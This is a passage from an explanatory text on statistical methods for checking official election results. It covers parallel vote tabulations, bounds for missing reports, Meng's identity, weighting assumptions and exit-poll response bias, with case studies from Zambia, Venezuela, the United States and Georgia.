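That is about one in 23,000. Even 300 stations would be enough for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

A match is also stronger evidence here. If 1,000 random stations all agree with the published results, the observers can be 95 percent confident that officials altered fewer than about 0.3 percent of stations. If stations are equal in size, switching every vote at the altered stations from one candidate to the other would make the national share wrong by no more than about 0.3 points, much less than Ghana's margin of 1.33.

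This test requires the commission to publish a result for every station, and those results must add up to the announced total, which anyone with the file can check. Some commissions refuse to publish station results, as Venezuela's did after the July 2024 election. The list of sampled stations must also stay secret, as in any PVT. A mismatch isn't necessarily fraud, since clerks make mistakes and some countries allow tabulation centres to correct a station's figures. The test also can't detect a count that was already false when officials announced it at the station, because the two figures will match. Finding such a count requires going back to the ballots, as a risk-limiting audit does.

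### Zambia in 2026: both tests together

Observers could use both methods in Zambia's election of 13 August 2026, although the second only on a small scale. CCMG (2026) received results from 1,491 of its 1,500 stations and estimated the share for Hichilema, now president, at 56.0 percent, plus or minus 1.7. The official result was 60.5 percent, about 5.2 standard errors higher. For turnout, CCMG estimated 53.5 percent, plus or minus 0.6, and the commission announced 57.23 percent, about 12 standard errors higher.

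The gap in turnout is consistent with the gap in Hichilema's share. Adding all of the roughly 328,000 extra votes to his estimated total would raise his share from 56 percent to about 59, and the remaining difference is within the margin of error. Rejecting the null hypothesis meant that the total was wrong, but Hichilema still won in the first round on both sets of figures, as CCMG stressed.

CCMG traced the problem to 30 of the 226 constituencies. About eleven of the 226 official turnouts would fall outside their sample ranges by chance alone, and a typical constituency had only six or seven sampled stations, so its margin of error was itself imprecise. But CCMG listed only constituencies where official turnout was around 10 points or more above the top of the range. In Solwezi North, the sample estimate was 46 percent, plus or minus 4 points, and the official figure was 93 percent. In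 Lusangazi Central, the official result also put the two main candidates in the opposite order from the sample. Official turnout had risen by 6 points on average since 2021 in the 30 constituencies and fallen by 15 in the other 196. CCMG picked the 30 for their high official turnout, which explains some of this difference but is unlikely to explain all 21 points.

The commission announced on election day that it would not publish results by polling station, according to the European Union's observation mission (EU EOM, 2026). Observers still obtained the station-level records that officials had used at the tally centres in four constituencies. These covered 24 stations in CCMG's sample, and the records matched CCMG's figures exactly at 13 of them. At ten others, Hichilema's party had gained votes between the polling station and the tally centre, 178 on average. At Fungulwe Primary School,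 its total rose from 407 to 808, while the other candidates' figures stayed the same. At the remaining station, the main opposition party had gained ten votes.

If innocent errors were equally likely to help either side, at least ten out of eleven would favour the president's party less than 1 percent of the time. Clerks who copy every other candidate's votes correctly are also unlikely to add a hundred or more to the same party's figure repeatedly. EU observers saw tabulation deteriorate after the commission suspended it for six hours on 14 August. Staff made sure that the computer figures matched the tally sheet in all the observations before the suspension and in 81 percent afterwards. No court has weighed this evidence in an election petition. allAfrica's *How Zambia Defeated an Election Petition Without Ever Arguing the Case* (2026) recounts that the government closed the courts on 24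 August, a day before the filing deadline, and officials then maintained that no petition had arrived in time.

The rate of 11 mismatches in 24 can't be extrapolated to the whole country, because the four constituencies weren't chosen at random. Three were already on CCMG's list of 30. In the fourth, Kalomo Central, the president's party had gained more than 160 votes at each of two of the five sampled stations. Matching revealed these changes, though they were too small to put the constituency on the list.

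In Mongu Central, by contrast, official turnout was almost 90 percent, 29 points above the top of CCMG's range, but all nine sampled stations matched the tally centre's records exactly. If officials had altered half of the constituency's stations without regard to where the observers were, the chance that all nine sampled stations were left unaltered would have been about one in 500. More likely, they added votes at stations where CCMG had no observer. Matching station records would not have revealed the problem without the comparison of totals.

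## Missing reports and selection bias

In Zambia in 2026, missing reports could not explain the gap between CCMG's estimate and the official result. Even if Hichilema had won every vote at the nine sampled stations that did not report, his estimated share would have risen by less than 0.3 points. In Venezuela in 2024, observers obtained results from only about two-thirds of a sample of 1,500 stations, yet their published margin of error was half a point, smaller than CCMG's.

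The formula for the margin of error uses only the stations that reported, so it gives the same result whether or not the missing stations resemble them.

### Worst-case bounds

Suppose that a fraction c of the sampled stations report. A candidate has a share p of the vote at those stations and an unknown share m at the missing ones. If every station has the same number of votes, the candidate's share in the full sample is:

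full-sample share = cp + (1 − c)m

Using p as the estimate gives an error of (1 − c)(p − m), the missing fraction multiplied by the gap between the reporting and missing stations. In the earlier example of 400 stations, a fifth were missing and the gap was 15 points, so the error was 3 points.

Nobody knows m, but it can't be lower than 0 or higher than 1. Putting in those two values gives the worst-case bounds:

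cp ≤ full-sample share ≤ cp + (1 − c)

The gap between the bounds is 1 − c, however many stations are in the sample. A completion rate of 98 percent leaves a gap of 2 points. A rate of 50 percent leaves 50 points, so a candidate with half the vote at the reporting stations could have anywhere from 25 to 75 percent in the full sample. CODEO's eight missing stations in Ghana in 2012 left a gap of about half a point, well below its margin of error of 1.33. NDI once expected first-time groups to receive 75 percent of reports within three hours, which would leave a gap of 25 points. This helps explain why it now insists on near-complete reporting.

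The bounds apply only to the sample, so sampling error is additional. They are also deliberately pessimistic, since missing stations are rarely unanimous. An analyst can instead calculate the vote share a candidate would need at the missing stations for the official result to be right, and then judge whether that share is believable. If officials in the 400-station example had announced 48 percent for candidate A, the candidate would have to have averaged 20 percent at the 80 missing stations, compared with 55 percent at the other 320.

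### Meng's identity

Worst-case bounds are of little use when hardly anyone responds, as in most opinion polls. It then helps to know how much error a slight link between responding and voting can cause. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng derived an exact formula for this, as Meng explained in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (2018):

sample average − population average = ρ × √[(1 − f)/f] × σ

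- f is the fraction of the population in the data
- σ is the standard deviation of the outcome across the population
- ρ is the correlation, across the population, between the outcome and being in the data

To derive the formula, let R be 1 if a person is in the data and 0 otherwise, and let G be 1 if the person supports the candidate and 0 otherwise. The mean of R is f, so the sample average of G is the mean of R × G divided by f. Subtracting the population average of G leaves the covariance of R and G divided by f. The covariance is the correlation multiplied by both standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √[f(1 − f)]. Dividing this standard deviation by f gives the middle term.

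Suppose that half of a population supports a candidate, so σ is 0.5, and that a survey reaches 1 percent of the population, with a correlation of 0.005:

error = 0.005 × √(0.99/0.01) × 0.5 = 0.025

About 10.5 of every 1,000 supporters respond to the survey, compared with 9.5 of every 1,000 opponents. This difference would be hard to notice, and the correlation between support and responding is only 0.005. The survey is still wrong by about 2.5 points, whether the population is a million or a billion.

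Meng found a correlation of roughly this size for Donald Trump's voters in a large survey before the 2016 American election, although it was negative because they were less likely to be in the data. Meng calculated that with such a correlation, responses from 1 percent of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, would be no more accurate than a simple random sample of about 400. The usual formula would give the 2.3 million responses a margin of error of less than 0.1 percentage points.

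A random draw keeps the correlation very small, typically about 1/√N in a population of N, though not exactly zero in any one sample. For 230 million people that is 0.00007. When people decide for themselves whether to respond, nothing keeps the correlation that low. If it stays at 0.005 while the population grows and the number of responses doesn't, the fraction of people who respond, f, shrinks and the error increases.

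The identity also applies to the 400 sampled stations. The correlation between reporting and candidate A's share was 0.4, eighty times that in the survey, but the error was only slightly larger. With 80 percent of the stations reporting, the middle term was 0.5, compared with almost 10 in the survey.

### What weighting assumes

Analysts often try to make up for missing reports by weighting, which means counting similar reports more heavily. Suppose a group samples 100 urban and 100 rural stations of equal size. All the urban stations report, and candidate A averages 40 percent there. Only 50 rural stations report, and A averages 60 percent in those. The plain average of the 150 reports is 46.7 percent, which underrepresents the rural stations. Counting each rural report twice raises the estimate to 50 percent.

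That is correct if the missing rural stations also average 60 percent. But if the missing stations are the remote ones, and A averages 80 percent there, the true figure is 55 percent. The group would have received the same 150 reports either way, so it can't tell from them which case it is in. Weighting relies on the assumption that the missing units in each category resemble the ones that reported.

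Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, calculated what a poll can establish without assuming that the people it missed would vote like those it interviewed. They used a New York Times/Siena poll from the summer of 2024, in which callers tried to reach more than 113,000 voters and interviewed 1,532. Among those who chose between Trump and Joe Biden, Trump had 54.4 percent, with a conventional margin of error of 2.5 points. With no knowledge of the other 98.6 percent of voters, the estimate becomes 50.1 percent, with a margin of 49.3 points that combines the largest possible bias with chance variation. Weighting by age, race or education can't narrow that range, because nobody knows how the missing people in each category would vote.

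Outside knowledge can narrow the 49.3-point range. If between 30 and 70 percent of nonrespondents supported Trump, the range shrinks to 19.7 points. If nonrespondents were between 0 and 10 points less favourable to Trump than respondents, the estimate is 49.5 percent, plus or minus 5.1 points. Even this fairly mild assumption doubles the conventional margin of error and removes Trump's lead.

Pollsters know how well their weights work only because they can compare their polls with the official result, and a group that is checking the official result can't use it to show that its own weights work. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) cites an average of 25 polls that had Kamala Harris ahead by 1.6 points in 2024, before Trump won by 1.5. That is a miss of about three points on the lead, far less than 49, which suggests that weighting corrected most of the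 bias.

Chooi applied Meng's identity to the 2024 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of 60,000 American adults. Its organisers had picked respondents from a pollster's panel to match a target list of adults on characteristics such as gender and race, but Trump's voters were still under-represented. The correlation between voting for Trump and being in the sample averaged −0.0030 across the states, compared with −0.0045 in 2016. Adding every undecided respondent to Trump's total didn't remove the shortfall.

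In Texas, the survey's 4,222 responses were about as informative on Trump's share as a random sample of 19 people. In Wyoming, 88 responses were about as informative as a random sample of 17. The larger sample was barely more informative because Texas also has many more voters, so the two samples covered similar fractions of their states' voters. These figures describe the survey before weighting, so they overstate the problem for a typical published poll, which is weighted.

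The correlations may also include errors other than missing people. Chooi calculated them from the gap between the survey and the result, so they also include any false answers or late changes of mind. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a commentary on surveys of COVID-19 vaccination, raises the same objection to using Meng's framework for surveys in general.

Chooi then corrected the 2024 figures with the correlations from 2016. The typical error in a state's estimate for Trump fell from 13 points to 5. Weights that the survey's organisers calculated after the election, partly from the results, left an error of 9 points. The correction worked because Trump's supporters were missing to a similar extent in both years, which nobody could have confirmed before the votes came in.

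### Venezuela's unpublished results

Venezuela's presidential election of 28 July 2024 had missing data on both sides. Shortly after midnight, with 80 percent of the results in, the National Electoral Council announced that President Nicolás Maduro had beaten Edmundo González, the main opposition alliance's candidate, by 51.2 percent to 44.2. On 2 August it updated the shares to 51.95 and 43.18 percent, based on 96.87 percent of the tally sheets, according to the *Review of tally sheets and electoral documents* (2024) by MOE Colombia, a Colombian observer group. The council published no results for individual polling stations.

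Venezuela's electoral council blamed a cyberattack for not publishing the station results. The Carter Center's *Observation of the 2024 Presidential Election in Venezuela*, the final report of an American observer mission, finds this unconvincing. Before the election, the council had described its transmission network as completely isolated from the internet. It later said the attack had hit its website, but it could still have given the parties the station results on a flash drive. The council also cancelled three audits. In one, auditors would have taken a random sample of voting machines and compared the results in each machine's memory with the printed tally sheet, the paper receipts and the figures at the central tally.

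Maduro asked the supreme court to verify the result, and it did so on 22 August. The court published no method and excluded the opposition's representatives, so its ruling adds little evidence. Two years after the election, Runrun.es' *A dos años del 28J* (2026) reported that the official figures were still not public.

### Five incomplete quick counts

Without station results, observers couldn't match their records against the council's one by one, but they could still compare totals. AltaVista, an independent civil-society project, used the seven strata that Figueiredo and colleagues had built from past elections. The designers listed the country's 30,026 stations by stratum and location and drew 1,500 of them at regular intervals, as Peru's observers had in 2001.

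They expected to lose some reports to poor phone coverage or intimidation. On election night they planned to weight the strata, assuming that missing stations didn't differ systematically from reporting ones in the same stratum. They considered this plausible but acknowledged that some differences might remain.

AltaVista (2024) estimated González's share of the vote at 66.12 percent and Maduro's at 31.39 percent, with margins of error of about half a point, and published photographs of the tally sheets with the estimate. Maduro led in only one stratum, the most favourable to the government, by 48.7 percent to 48.4 percent. His official share was more than 20 points, or about 79 standard errors, above the estimate.

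That number is nearly meaningless, because AltaVista had verified results from only 997 of its 1,500 stations. If Maduro had won every vote at the other 503, his share in the full sample would have been about 54.4 percent, so the worst-case bounds don't exclude the official result. But for that result to be right, he would have needed about 93 percent of the vote at the missing stations, nearly twice his share in his best stratum.

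*Edmundo Gonzalez Urrutia ganó la elección presidencial en Venezuela* (2024), an unsigned bulletin that favoured the opposition, lists four more quick counts. It doesn't name their organisers, so one of the counts may be an earlier stage of AltaVista's. The last column of the table shows Maduro's share if every vote at the missing stations had gone to him.

| Count | Stations sought | Completion rate | Maduro at reporting stations | Maduro's highest possible share |
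|---|---|---|---|---|
| AltaVista | 1,500 | 66.5% | 31.39% | 54.4% |
| Quick count 1 | 1,000 | 58.39% | 30.01% | 59.1% |
| Quick count 2 | 1,500 | 72.07% | 30.48% | 49.9% |
| Quick count 3 | 1,500 | 57.70% | 31.11% | 60.3% |
| Quick count 4 | 30,026 | 47.32% | 29.12% | 66.5% |

Only quick count 2 has an upper bound below the official 51.95 percent:

0.7207 × 30.48 + 27.93 = 49.9 percent

When a candidate has about 30.5 percent at the reporting stations, the upper bound falls below 51.95 percent only if more than 69 percent of the sample has reported. A group needs far more reports when the official result is closer to the sample result. To rule out an official result of 50 percent when the reporting stations show 48 percent, it would need reports from over 96 percent of the sample.

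Sampling error weakens this result. The bulletin gives quick count 2 a margin of 1.18 points, which would raise the limit to 51.1 percent. But that margin comes from the stations that reported. If the other 28 percent of the sample had been unanimous for Maduro, results would have varied much more between stations. The margin would then be about 1.8 points, if we treat the sample as a simple random one, and the limit would be 51.7 percent. The official 51.95 percent is still above that limit, but the 51.2 percent from election night is below it.

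The calculation also assumes that the missing stations had as many votes, on average, as the others. If every registered voter had turned out at the missing stations and 60 percent elsewhere, the upper bound would be about 58 percent. But the council put national turnout at about 60 percent, and AltaVista found 60.8 percent at its reporting stations, so someone who accepts the official result can't easily argue that turnout was much higher at the missing ones.

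All five counts put Maduro between 29 and 32 percent. This agreement makes an unlucky sample or an arithmetic error less likely, but it isn't strong evidence about the missing stations. The bulletin describes government supporters forcing opposition witnesses out of polling stations. If that happened mostly in Maduro's strongholds, every count that relied on those witnesses would have included too few stations from those areas.

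### The tally sheets

González's campaign tried to collect the result from every station, as NAMFREL had in the Philippines. Each voting machine in Venezuela prints a tally sheet when the polls close, and the parties' agents are entitled to copies. By 1 August the campaign had posted sheets from 24,532 stations, or 81.7 percent. On those sheets, González had 7,156,462 votes (67.1 percent) and Maduro had 3,241,461 (30.4 percent). The count had no sampling error because nobody had drawn a sample, and its only gap was the missing sheets from 5,494 stations.

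The Carter Center could calculate bounds without assuming that stations were equal in size, because the council had given the parties a list of registered voters per station before the election. The missing stations averaged 651 registered voters, compared with 723 for the rest. Together they had 3,576,544 registered voters, fewer than González's lead of 3,915,001 votes. Even if all of those voters had turned out and voted for Maduro, he would have lost by about 48 percent to 50.

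MOE Colombia reached the same conclusion with stricter data. It used only the 21,952 sheets that its software could read and accepted the council's figure for the total number of votes. Subtracting the votes on those sheets from the official total leaves about 2.8 million, which is less than González's lead of 3.5 million on the sheets.

A simpler comparison needs no assumption about how the stations whose sheets are missing voted. The council gave González 5,326,104 votes in the whole country, and the posted sheets contain 1.8 million more than that. As in Ilocos Norte in 1986, a partial count exceeds the total reported for the whole area. The council's own total left out about 940 stations, but to make up the difference each would have needed nearly 2,000 votes for González, and the average on the posted sheets was 292.

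The official result can therefore be correct only if many of the sheets are false. The government alleged a massive forgery. The Carter Center examined original sheets and found that they were printed on the council's security paper and carried the signatures of polling staff and party agents, as well as the machines' digital signatures. It also compared a random sample of 100 posted images with the campaign's spreadsheet and found no discrepancies, so it could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 3 percent of the entries were wrong. MOE Colombia found no errors in a similar number of checks.

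A spreadsheet that matches the images doesn't prove that the machines printed those sheets on election night, or that the sheets match the votes. *On the validity of vote counts published by the Venezuelan opposition* (Kronick, 2024) addresses both points. Maduro's agents were entitled to copies of the same sheets, and Kronick knew of no credible case of anyone producing a conflicting one. The machines also print a paper receipt for each vote. After the polls close, staff are supposed to open about 55 percent of the ballot boxes, chosen at random on the spot, and count the receipts by hand in front of all the parties. A journalist who covers Venezuelan elections told Kronick that the real proportion was closer to 30 percent.

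Even at a hand-count rate of 30 percent, thousands of hand counts would have contradicted the tally sheets if the sheets didn't match the receipts. The campaign hadn't collected the hand-count forms systematically, but witnesses sent Kronick photographs of several dozen, and all the legible ones matched the tally sheets. Those witnesses were on González's side, so the photographs are weak evidence. The government's silence is stronger evidence, because the council holds the forms and had every reason to publish any that favoured Maduro.

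The missing sheets came disproportionately from areas that leaned towards the government. In the 2015 legislative election, the opposition won 55 percent at the stations whose sheets the campaign later obtained and 48 percent at the others. Kronick used each station's voting history to estimate that González won about 60 percent at the stations with missing sheets and about 66 percent nationally, compared with 67 percent on the sheets the campaign obtained. By this estimate, selection bias inflated the campaign's figure by only about one point.

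AltaVista's weighted estimate of 66.12 percent is very close to Kronick's, but both used past elections to fill in results for the missing stations. If voting at those stations had differed sharply from past elections in 2024, both estimates would be wrong in the same direction.

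## Exit polls as a check on the count

An exit poll asks voters how they voted as they leave the polling station. It doesn't use the official count, so it could expose a false station count that a parallel vote tabulation would copy. But voters can refuse to answer, or answer untruthfully.

### How pollsters conduct an exit poll

The American firms Edison Media Research and Mitofsky International ran the exit poll for six news organisations in the presidential election of 2 November 2004, between President George W. Bush and John Kerry. According to their *Evaluation of Edison/Mitofsky Election System 2004* (2005), they sampled polling places in each state, 1,480 in all. At each one an interviewer counted the voters coming out and approached every k-th voter with a questionnaire. At small polling places k could be 1, so the interviewer approached everyone, and at the largest it was often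 10. The fixed interval is meant to stop interviewers from picking people who look friendly.

About 53 percent of the selected voters filled in the questionnaire. Most of the others refused, and the interviewers failed to reach roughly one in nine. Interviewers noted the apparent age, race and sex of everyone they missed, and the pollsters weighted the answers to match. They couldn't correct for a shortage of Bush voters in the same way, because interviewers couldn't see how the people they missed had voted.

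As the official returns came in, the pollsters adjusted the answers to match the official result in each region of a state. That makes sense for a news organisation that wants to know how women or churchgoers voted, but the adjusted poll is no longer independent of the count.

Freeman (2004), in *The Unexplained Exit Poll Discrepancy*, recorded a change in CNN's exit poll figures for Ohio. At 12:21 a.m. CNN's website showed Kerry with 51 percent of men and 53 percent of women, or 52.1 percent of all 1,963 respondents. At 1:41 a.m. the page covered 2,020 respondents and implied 48.6 percent for Kerry, almost exactly his official 48.5. Even if all 57 additional respondents had voted for Bush, Kerry's share would have fallen only to about 50.6 percent, so the rest of the drop came from reweighting. Freeman complains that researchers at Caltech and MIT then used adjusted figures like these to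 conclude that the exit polls agreed with the count.

### When one side answers more often

Suppose that candidate A has a true share p of the vote. A's supporters answer the poll at rate a, and B's supporters answer at rate b. The interviewers then collect answers from the two groups in the proportion pa to (1 − p)b, so A's expected share in the poll is:

expected share = pa / [pa + (1 − p)b]

In a tied race, with response rates of 56 percent for A's supporters and 50 percent for B's, this gives:

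0.5 × 0.56 / (0.5 × 0.56 + 0.5 × 0.50) = 0.528

The poll shows A ahead by 52.8% to 47.2%, a lead of about 5.7 points, even if every answer is truthful and regardless of the sample size.

For a tied race, the false lead simplifies to (a − b)/(a + b), so it depends only on the ratio between the two rates. Rates of 28 and 25 percent produce the same false lead as 56 and 50. A high overall completion rate limits how unequal the two rates can be, but if 95 percent of voters answered and all the refusals came from B's side, A would still appear to lead by 5.3 points.

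### The United States in 2004

The national exit poll had Kerry ahead 51 to 48 percent, but Bush won by about 2.5 points. Freeman, a researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, found that the official margin favoured Bush more than the exit poll did in ten of eleven closely contested states.

Freeman then calculated whether chance could explain the gaps in the three most important ones. In Ohio, the standard error for a simple random sample of 1,963 voters is 1.13 points. Increasing it by 30 percent to allow for clustering gives 1.47, so Kerry's share in the poll was about 2.4 standard errors above his official share. The probability of a miss at least that large in Kerry's favour is 0.0073. The corresponding figures for Florida and Pennsylvania are 0.0164 and 0.0126. Multiplying the three gives odds of 662,000 to one against. (The first version of the paper had put the odds at 250 million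 to one, on the assumption that stratification cancelled out the effect of clustering.)

These odds apply only if the polls had no systematic bias and the errors in the three states were independent. If Kerry's voters were more willing than Bush's to answer pollsters in Ohio, they were probably more willing in Pennsylvania too, and a single cause could then explain all three misses. Freeman stated both assumptions and called fraud "as yet an unfounded conclusion". But he argued that unequal refusal was also only a hypothesis, and that the pollsters needed independent evidence for it. He cited Germany, where exit polls in three national elections had missed the parties' official shares by an average of only 0.26 percentage points.

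Freeman's figures probably understated the discrepancy. Freeman assumed that CNN's late-night numbers came from exit interviews alone, but according to Edison Media Research and Mitofsky International, the figures they supplied for analysis that evening combined exit interviews with pre-election polls. In Minnesota, Kerry's official lead was 3.5 points. He led by 9.0 points in Freeman's data and by 8.8 in the combined figures, but by 14.3 in the interviews alone.

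The two firms published their own evaluation in January 2005. They first checked whether their sample of precincts was unrepresentative by replacing the interviews with the official returns from the same precincts. The resulting estimates of the states' margins erred toward Bush by an average of only 0.43 points, so the choice of precincts did not explain the gap between the polls and the count. This check can't show whether the counts were accurate, because it compares official figures with other official figures.

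The error had to come from within the precincts. The pollsters define within-precinct error as the difference between the candidates' margin in a precinct's exit poll and their margin in its official count. Across 1,460 precincts it averaged 6.5 points in Kerry's favour. It had also favoured the Democrat in each of the previous four presidential elections, by between 1.8 and 5.0 points, which weakens the comparison with Germany.

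Edison Media Research and Mitofsky International calculated that response rates of 56 percent among Kerry's voters and 50 percent among Bush's would account for the whole error. The formula gives 5.7 points for those rates, but rates of 56.45 and 49.55, which round to the same figures, give 6.5. The pollsters called the rates hypothetical, because they had no way to measure response by party. Their better evidence is that the error varied with the conditions of the interview:

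| Precincts | Average overstatement of Kerry's margin |
|---|---|
| Interviewer inside the polling place | 5.3 points |
| Interviewer more than 100 feet away | 12.3 points |
| Interviewer approached every voter | 3.9 points |
| Interviewer approached every tenth voter | 10.5 points |
| Interviewer aged 35 or over | about 5.5 points |
| Interviewer under 35 | 7.7 points |

Fraud in the count has no obvious connection with the age of the interviewer outside the polling place. The interval between interviews matters even more. An interviewer who has to count off ten people has more chances to lose count and approach someone who seems willing. Interviewers who approached everybody had no such choice, so refusals probably explain much of the remaining 3.9 points.

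The interviewers' distance from the polling place is more ambiguous, because local officials often decided where they could stand. Someone who suspects fraud could argue that the officials who kept interviewers away were also the most likely to miscount.

A single pair of response rates can't explain the error in every precinct. If 56 percent of Kerry voters and 50 percent of Bush voters had responded everywhere, the poll would have overstated Kerry's margin by about 2 points in a precinct that split 90 to 10 either way. The average overstatement was 10 points in the 40 precincts where Bush had at least 80 percent of the vote, and zero in Kerry's 90 strongest precincts. The median in the Bush precincts was 5.8 points, so a few extreme cases raised the average, but even the median is well above 2. Either the gap in response rates varied between precincts or something else contributed.

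The pollsters also looked for signs of rigged voting machines. The exit polls overstated Kerry's margin by 7.1 points where people voted on touch screens and by 6.6 where they used punch cards, so the pollsters found no support for the theory that someone had tampered with the newer machines. In small towns and rural areas, the overstatement was 6.0 points with touch screens and 0.8 with punch cards. But those figures come from only 88 and 50 precincts, and errors typically varied by about 18 points between precincts, so the difference is only about 1.6 standard errors. In larger places, the error was larger with punch cards. Comparing machines this way would miss fraud that affected all types of equipment equally.

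The strongest evidence against the exit poll predates the vote count. At 4:30 p.m. on election day, the pollsters warned their main clients that they expected large errors in nine states and that the exit polls probably overstated Kerry's support in seven of them. They based the warning on the gap between the exit interviews and estimates from pre-election polls. Those estimates overstated Kerry's margin by an average of 2.0 points, compared with 5.0 for the exit interviews.

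The evaluation didn't end the dispute. *And speaking of MIT educated PhDs…* (2004), a post on the polling blog Mystery Pollster, had credited Freeman with a useful contribution in reporting the late-night data. A later post on the blog quoted a review saying that some of the causes the pollsters suggested in their evaluation were only hypotheses and couldn't explain "in a strict causal sense" what had happened. In *A Corrupted Election*, Freeman and Mitteldorf went further than Freeman's first paper and argued that the exit polls had been right.

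Unequal response is the better explanation, given the error's history, its link to interviewing conditions and the early warning, but the exit poll alone couldn't prove it. Hand recounts in a random sample of the polled precincts would have tested the count much more directly.

### Georgia in 2024

ISFED, whose formula had caused much trouble in 2020, again ran a parallel vote tabulation (PVT) for Georgia's parliamentary election of 26 October 2024. Two exit polls contradicted the PVT. Civil.ge's *Official Results of 2024 Vote* (2024) puts the ruling party, Georgian Dream, at 53.92 percent with over 99.97 percent of precincts counted.

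ISFED's *Summary Statement on Georgia's Parliamentary Election on October 26, 2024* (2024) reports that the PVT was consistent with the official result. It also says that this match can't be used to judge whether the election was valid, and that ISFED would not release its precise estimates. Its observers reported people tracking voters outside 31 percent of polling stations and alleged bribery outside 13 percent. Officials failed to protect the secrecy of the vote at 9 percent of stations, and another 9 percent figure covers stations with problems inking voters' fingers, which is done to stop people from voting twice. ISFED's separate assessment found inking problems at 1 percent of stations in the 2021 local elections.

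ISFED followed only part of the advice that Brothers and colleagues give for elections with widespread manipulation, since it withheld its numbers but announced that they matched the official result. The speaker of parliament, Shalva Papuashvili, accused ISFED of concealing its report and demanded the full results, according to Agenda.ge's *Parliament Speaker urges ISFED NGO to release full results* (2024). He stressed that even ISFED had found the same result as the election commission. The government could therefore use the match as an endorsement, while outsiders couldn't see how close the match was.

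The match is still credible. ISFED had just condemned the election, so it had little reason to invent a finding that helped Georgian Dream. NDI's own observers found that the pre-election period had failed to meet fundamental democratic standards, yet NDI (2024) expressed great confidence in ISFED's method and care. ISFED's margin of error in 2020 was 0.7 points, which gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a one-point error. If the 2024 sample was about as precise, ISFED would almost certainly have detected an error of 8 or 13 points in how the station results were added up.

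Two exit polls appeared to show errors of that size. Goncharova (2024) lists the sponsors in *Georgia election results indicate possible manipulation, two US pollsters say*. The pro-opposition television channel Formula hired Edison Research, one of the two firms behind the American poll of 2004. Mtavari Arkhi, another pro-opposition channel, hired HarrisX, also an American firm. The pro-government channel Imedi hired a Georgian pollster, GORBI, which gave Georgian Dream 56 percent. Each channel's poll favoured the side the channel supported.

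On election night, Edison Research (2024) gave Georgian Dream 41 percent. HarrisX (2024) first gave it 42 percent, then revised the figure to 44.4 percent after adding votes from abroad and reweighting by turnout, age and gender. The last two rows of the table show the response rates that would reconcile each poll with the official result if all respondents answered truthfully.

| | Edison Research | HarrisX |
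|---|---|---|
| Voters interviewed | 14,946 | 12,007 |
| Polling stations | 115 | 125 |
| Response rate | 38% | 26.6% |
| Published margin of error | 2.5 points | 0.9 points |
| Estimate for Georgian Dream | 41% | 44.4% |
| Response rate needed among Georgian Dream's voters | 29% | about 23% |
| Response rate needed among other voters | 49% | about 31% |

HarrisX's 44.4 percent for Georgian Dream is a share of all respondents, including the 2.7 percent who wouldn't say how they had voted and the 0.7 percent who cast blank or spoiled ballots. Excluding both groups raises the party's share to about 46 percent, the figure used to calculate the response rates in the table, and narrows the gap with the official result from 9.5 points to about 8.

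In a review published on 1 November, Edison Research (2024) said that normal variation alone couldn't explain the 13-point gap and that the gap suggested "local-level manipulation of the vote", most pronounced at certain rural stations. HarrisX called the official result "statistically impossible". In 27 of the country's 73 districts, it identified discrepancies that it considered unexplainable, amounting to at least 172,523 votes.

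HarrisX's margin of error of 0.9 points would be right for 12,007 people chosen one at a time, but HarrisX sampled them in clusters at 125 polling stations. Edison's margin of 2.5 points, for a similar design, is more realistic. A gap of 8 points is too large to be due to chance even with the wider margin.

HarrisX adjusted for refusals only by age and gender, although almost three-quarters of the people its interviewers contacted refused to take part. Those people may have voted differently from respondents of the same age and gender, so HarrisX claimed too much when it said it had accounted "fully for any kind of non-response bias".

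The district figures are weaker still. HarrisX visited 125 stations in 73 districts, fewer than two per district on average, and one or two stations may not represent a district. In Marneuli, HarrisX's most striking case, Georgian Dream had 40 percent in the poll and 80 percent in the official count. The party had won 48 percent there in 2020. Civil.ge notes that Georgian Dream officially won between 67 and 82 percent in most districts of the surrounding region, parts of which have long supported whichever party is in power.

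But unequal refusal is also a poor explanation for Marneuli, because other voters would have had to answer the exit poll about six times as readily as Georgian Dream voters. ISFED's observers saw ballot stuffing at only two polling stations in the country, both in Marneuli.

Edison's own record gave it a stronger argument, since its five earlier exit polls in Georgia had understated Georgian Dream by an average of less than 2 points. Osmanov, Ghaghanidze and colleagues (2024) list some of the results: 51 percent in the poll against 54 in the count in 2012, 46 against 48 in 2016, and 40 against 39 in the presidential election of 2018. Response rates alone could explain the 2012 gap if other voters were about 1.13 times as likely to respond as Georgian Dream voters. For 2024, the ratio would have to be 1.68. Something had changed since the earlier elections, though it may have been people's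 willingness to answer.

Edison's estimate is harder to interpret because the firm weights by past votes at each station and removes or reweights data from stations that show interference, interviewer error or evidence of fraud. If Edison discounted stations because Georgian Dream did unexpectedly well in the interviews there, it partly assumed what it then claimed to find. Its review doesn't give an estimate without these corrections.

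Osmanov and colleagues looked for fraud using only the official data. They simulated elections in which Georgian Dream won about 54 percent, compared the spread of precinct results with the official spread, and estimated that the most probable number of manipulated votes was 175,000. This is close to HarrisX's 172,523 but supports it only weakly. The simulation assumes that precincts in the same district should have similar results because voters are assigned to them more or less at random, often by street. But a district can contain both a town and villages with different ethnic majorities, so an honest election can produce a wider spread than the simulation allows.

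### Explanations that fit both results

ISFED's tabulation matched the official totals, so it is very unlikely that someone changed them after the stations had announced their counts. A satisfactory explanation has to account for why the two American firms' polls showed less support for Georgian Dream than the official totals did, without assuming that the stations' counts were altered afterwards.

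Pressure on voters could make an exit poll differ from the count even when a PVT matches it, because a PVT includes coerced votes. But people who vote for the ruling party out of fear create this gap only if they refuse to answer the exit poll or name the party they would have preferred. If they report their vote truthfully, the exit poll will match the count too. To explain Edison's whole gap, about 13 percent of all voters would have had to vote for Georgian Dream and then name another party, or about 22 percent would have had to vote for it and then refuse to answer.

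There is good evidence that voters were pressured, but not that the pressure affected the result. Observers from ODIHR, the election-monitoring office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, reported that many voters felt intimidated by surveillance linked to the ruling party. InterPressNews' *OSCE/ODIHR* adds that ballot secrecy was potentially compromised in 24 percent of ODIHR's observations.

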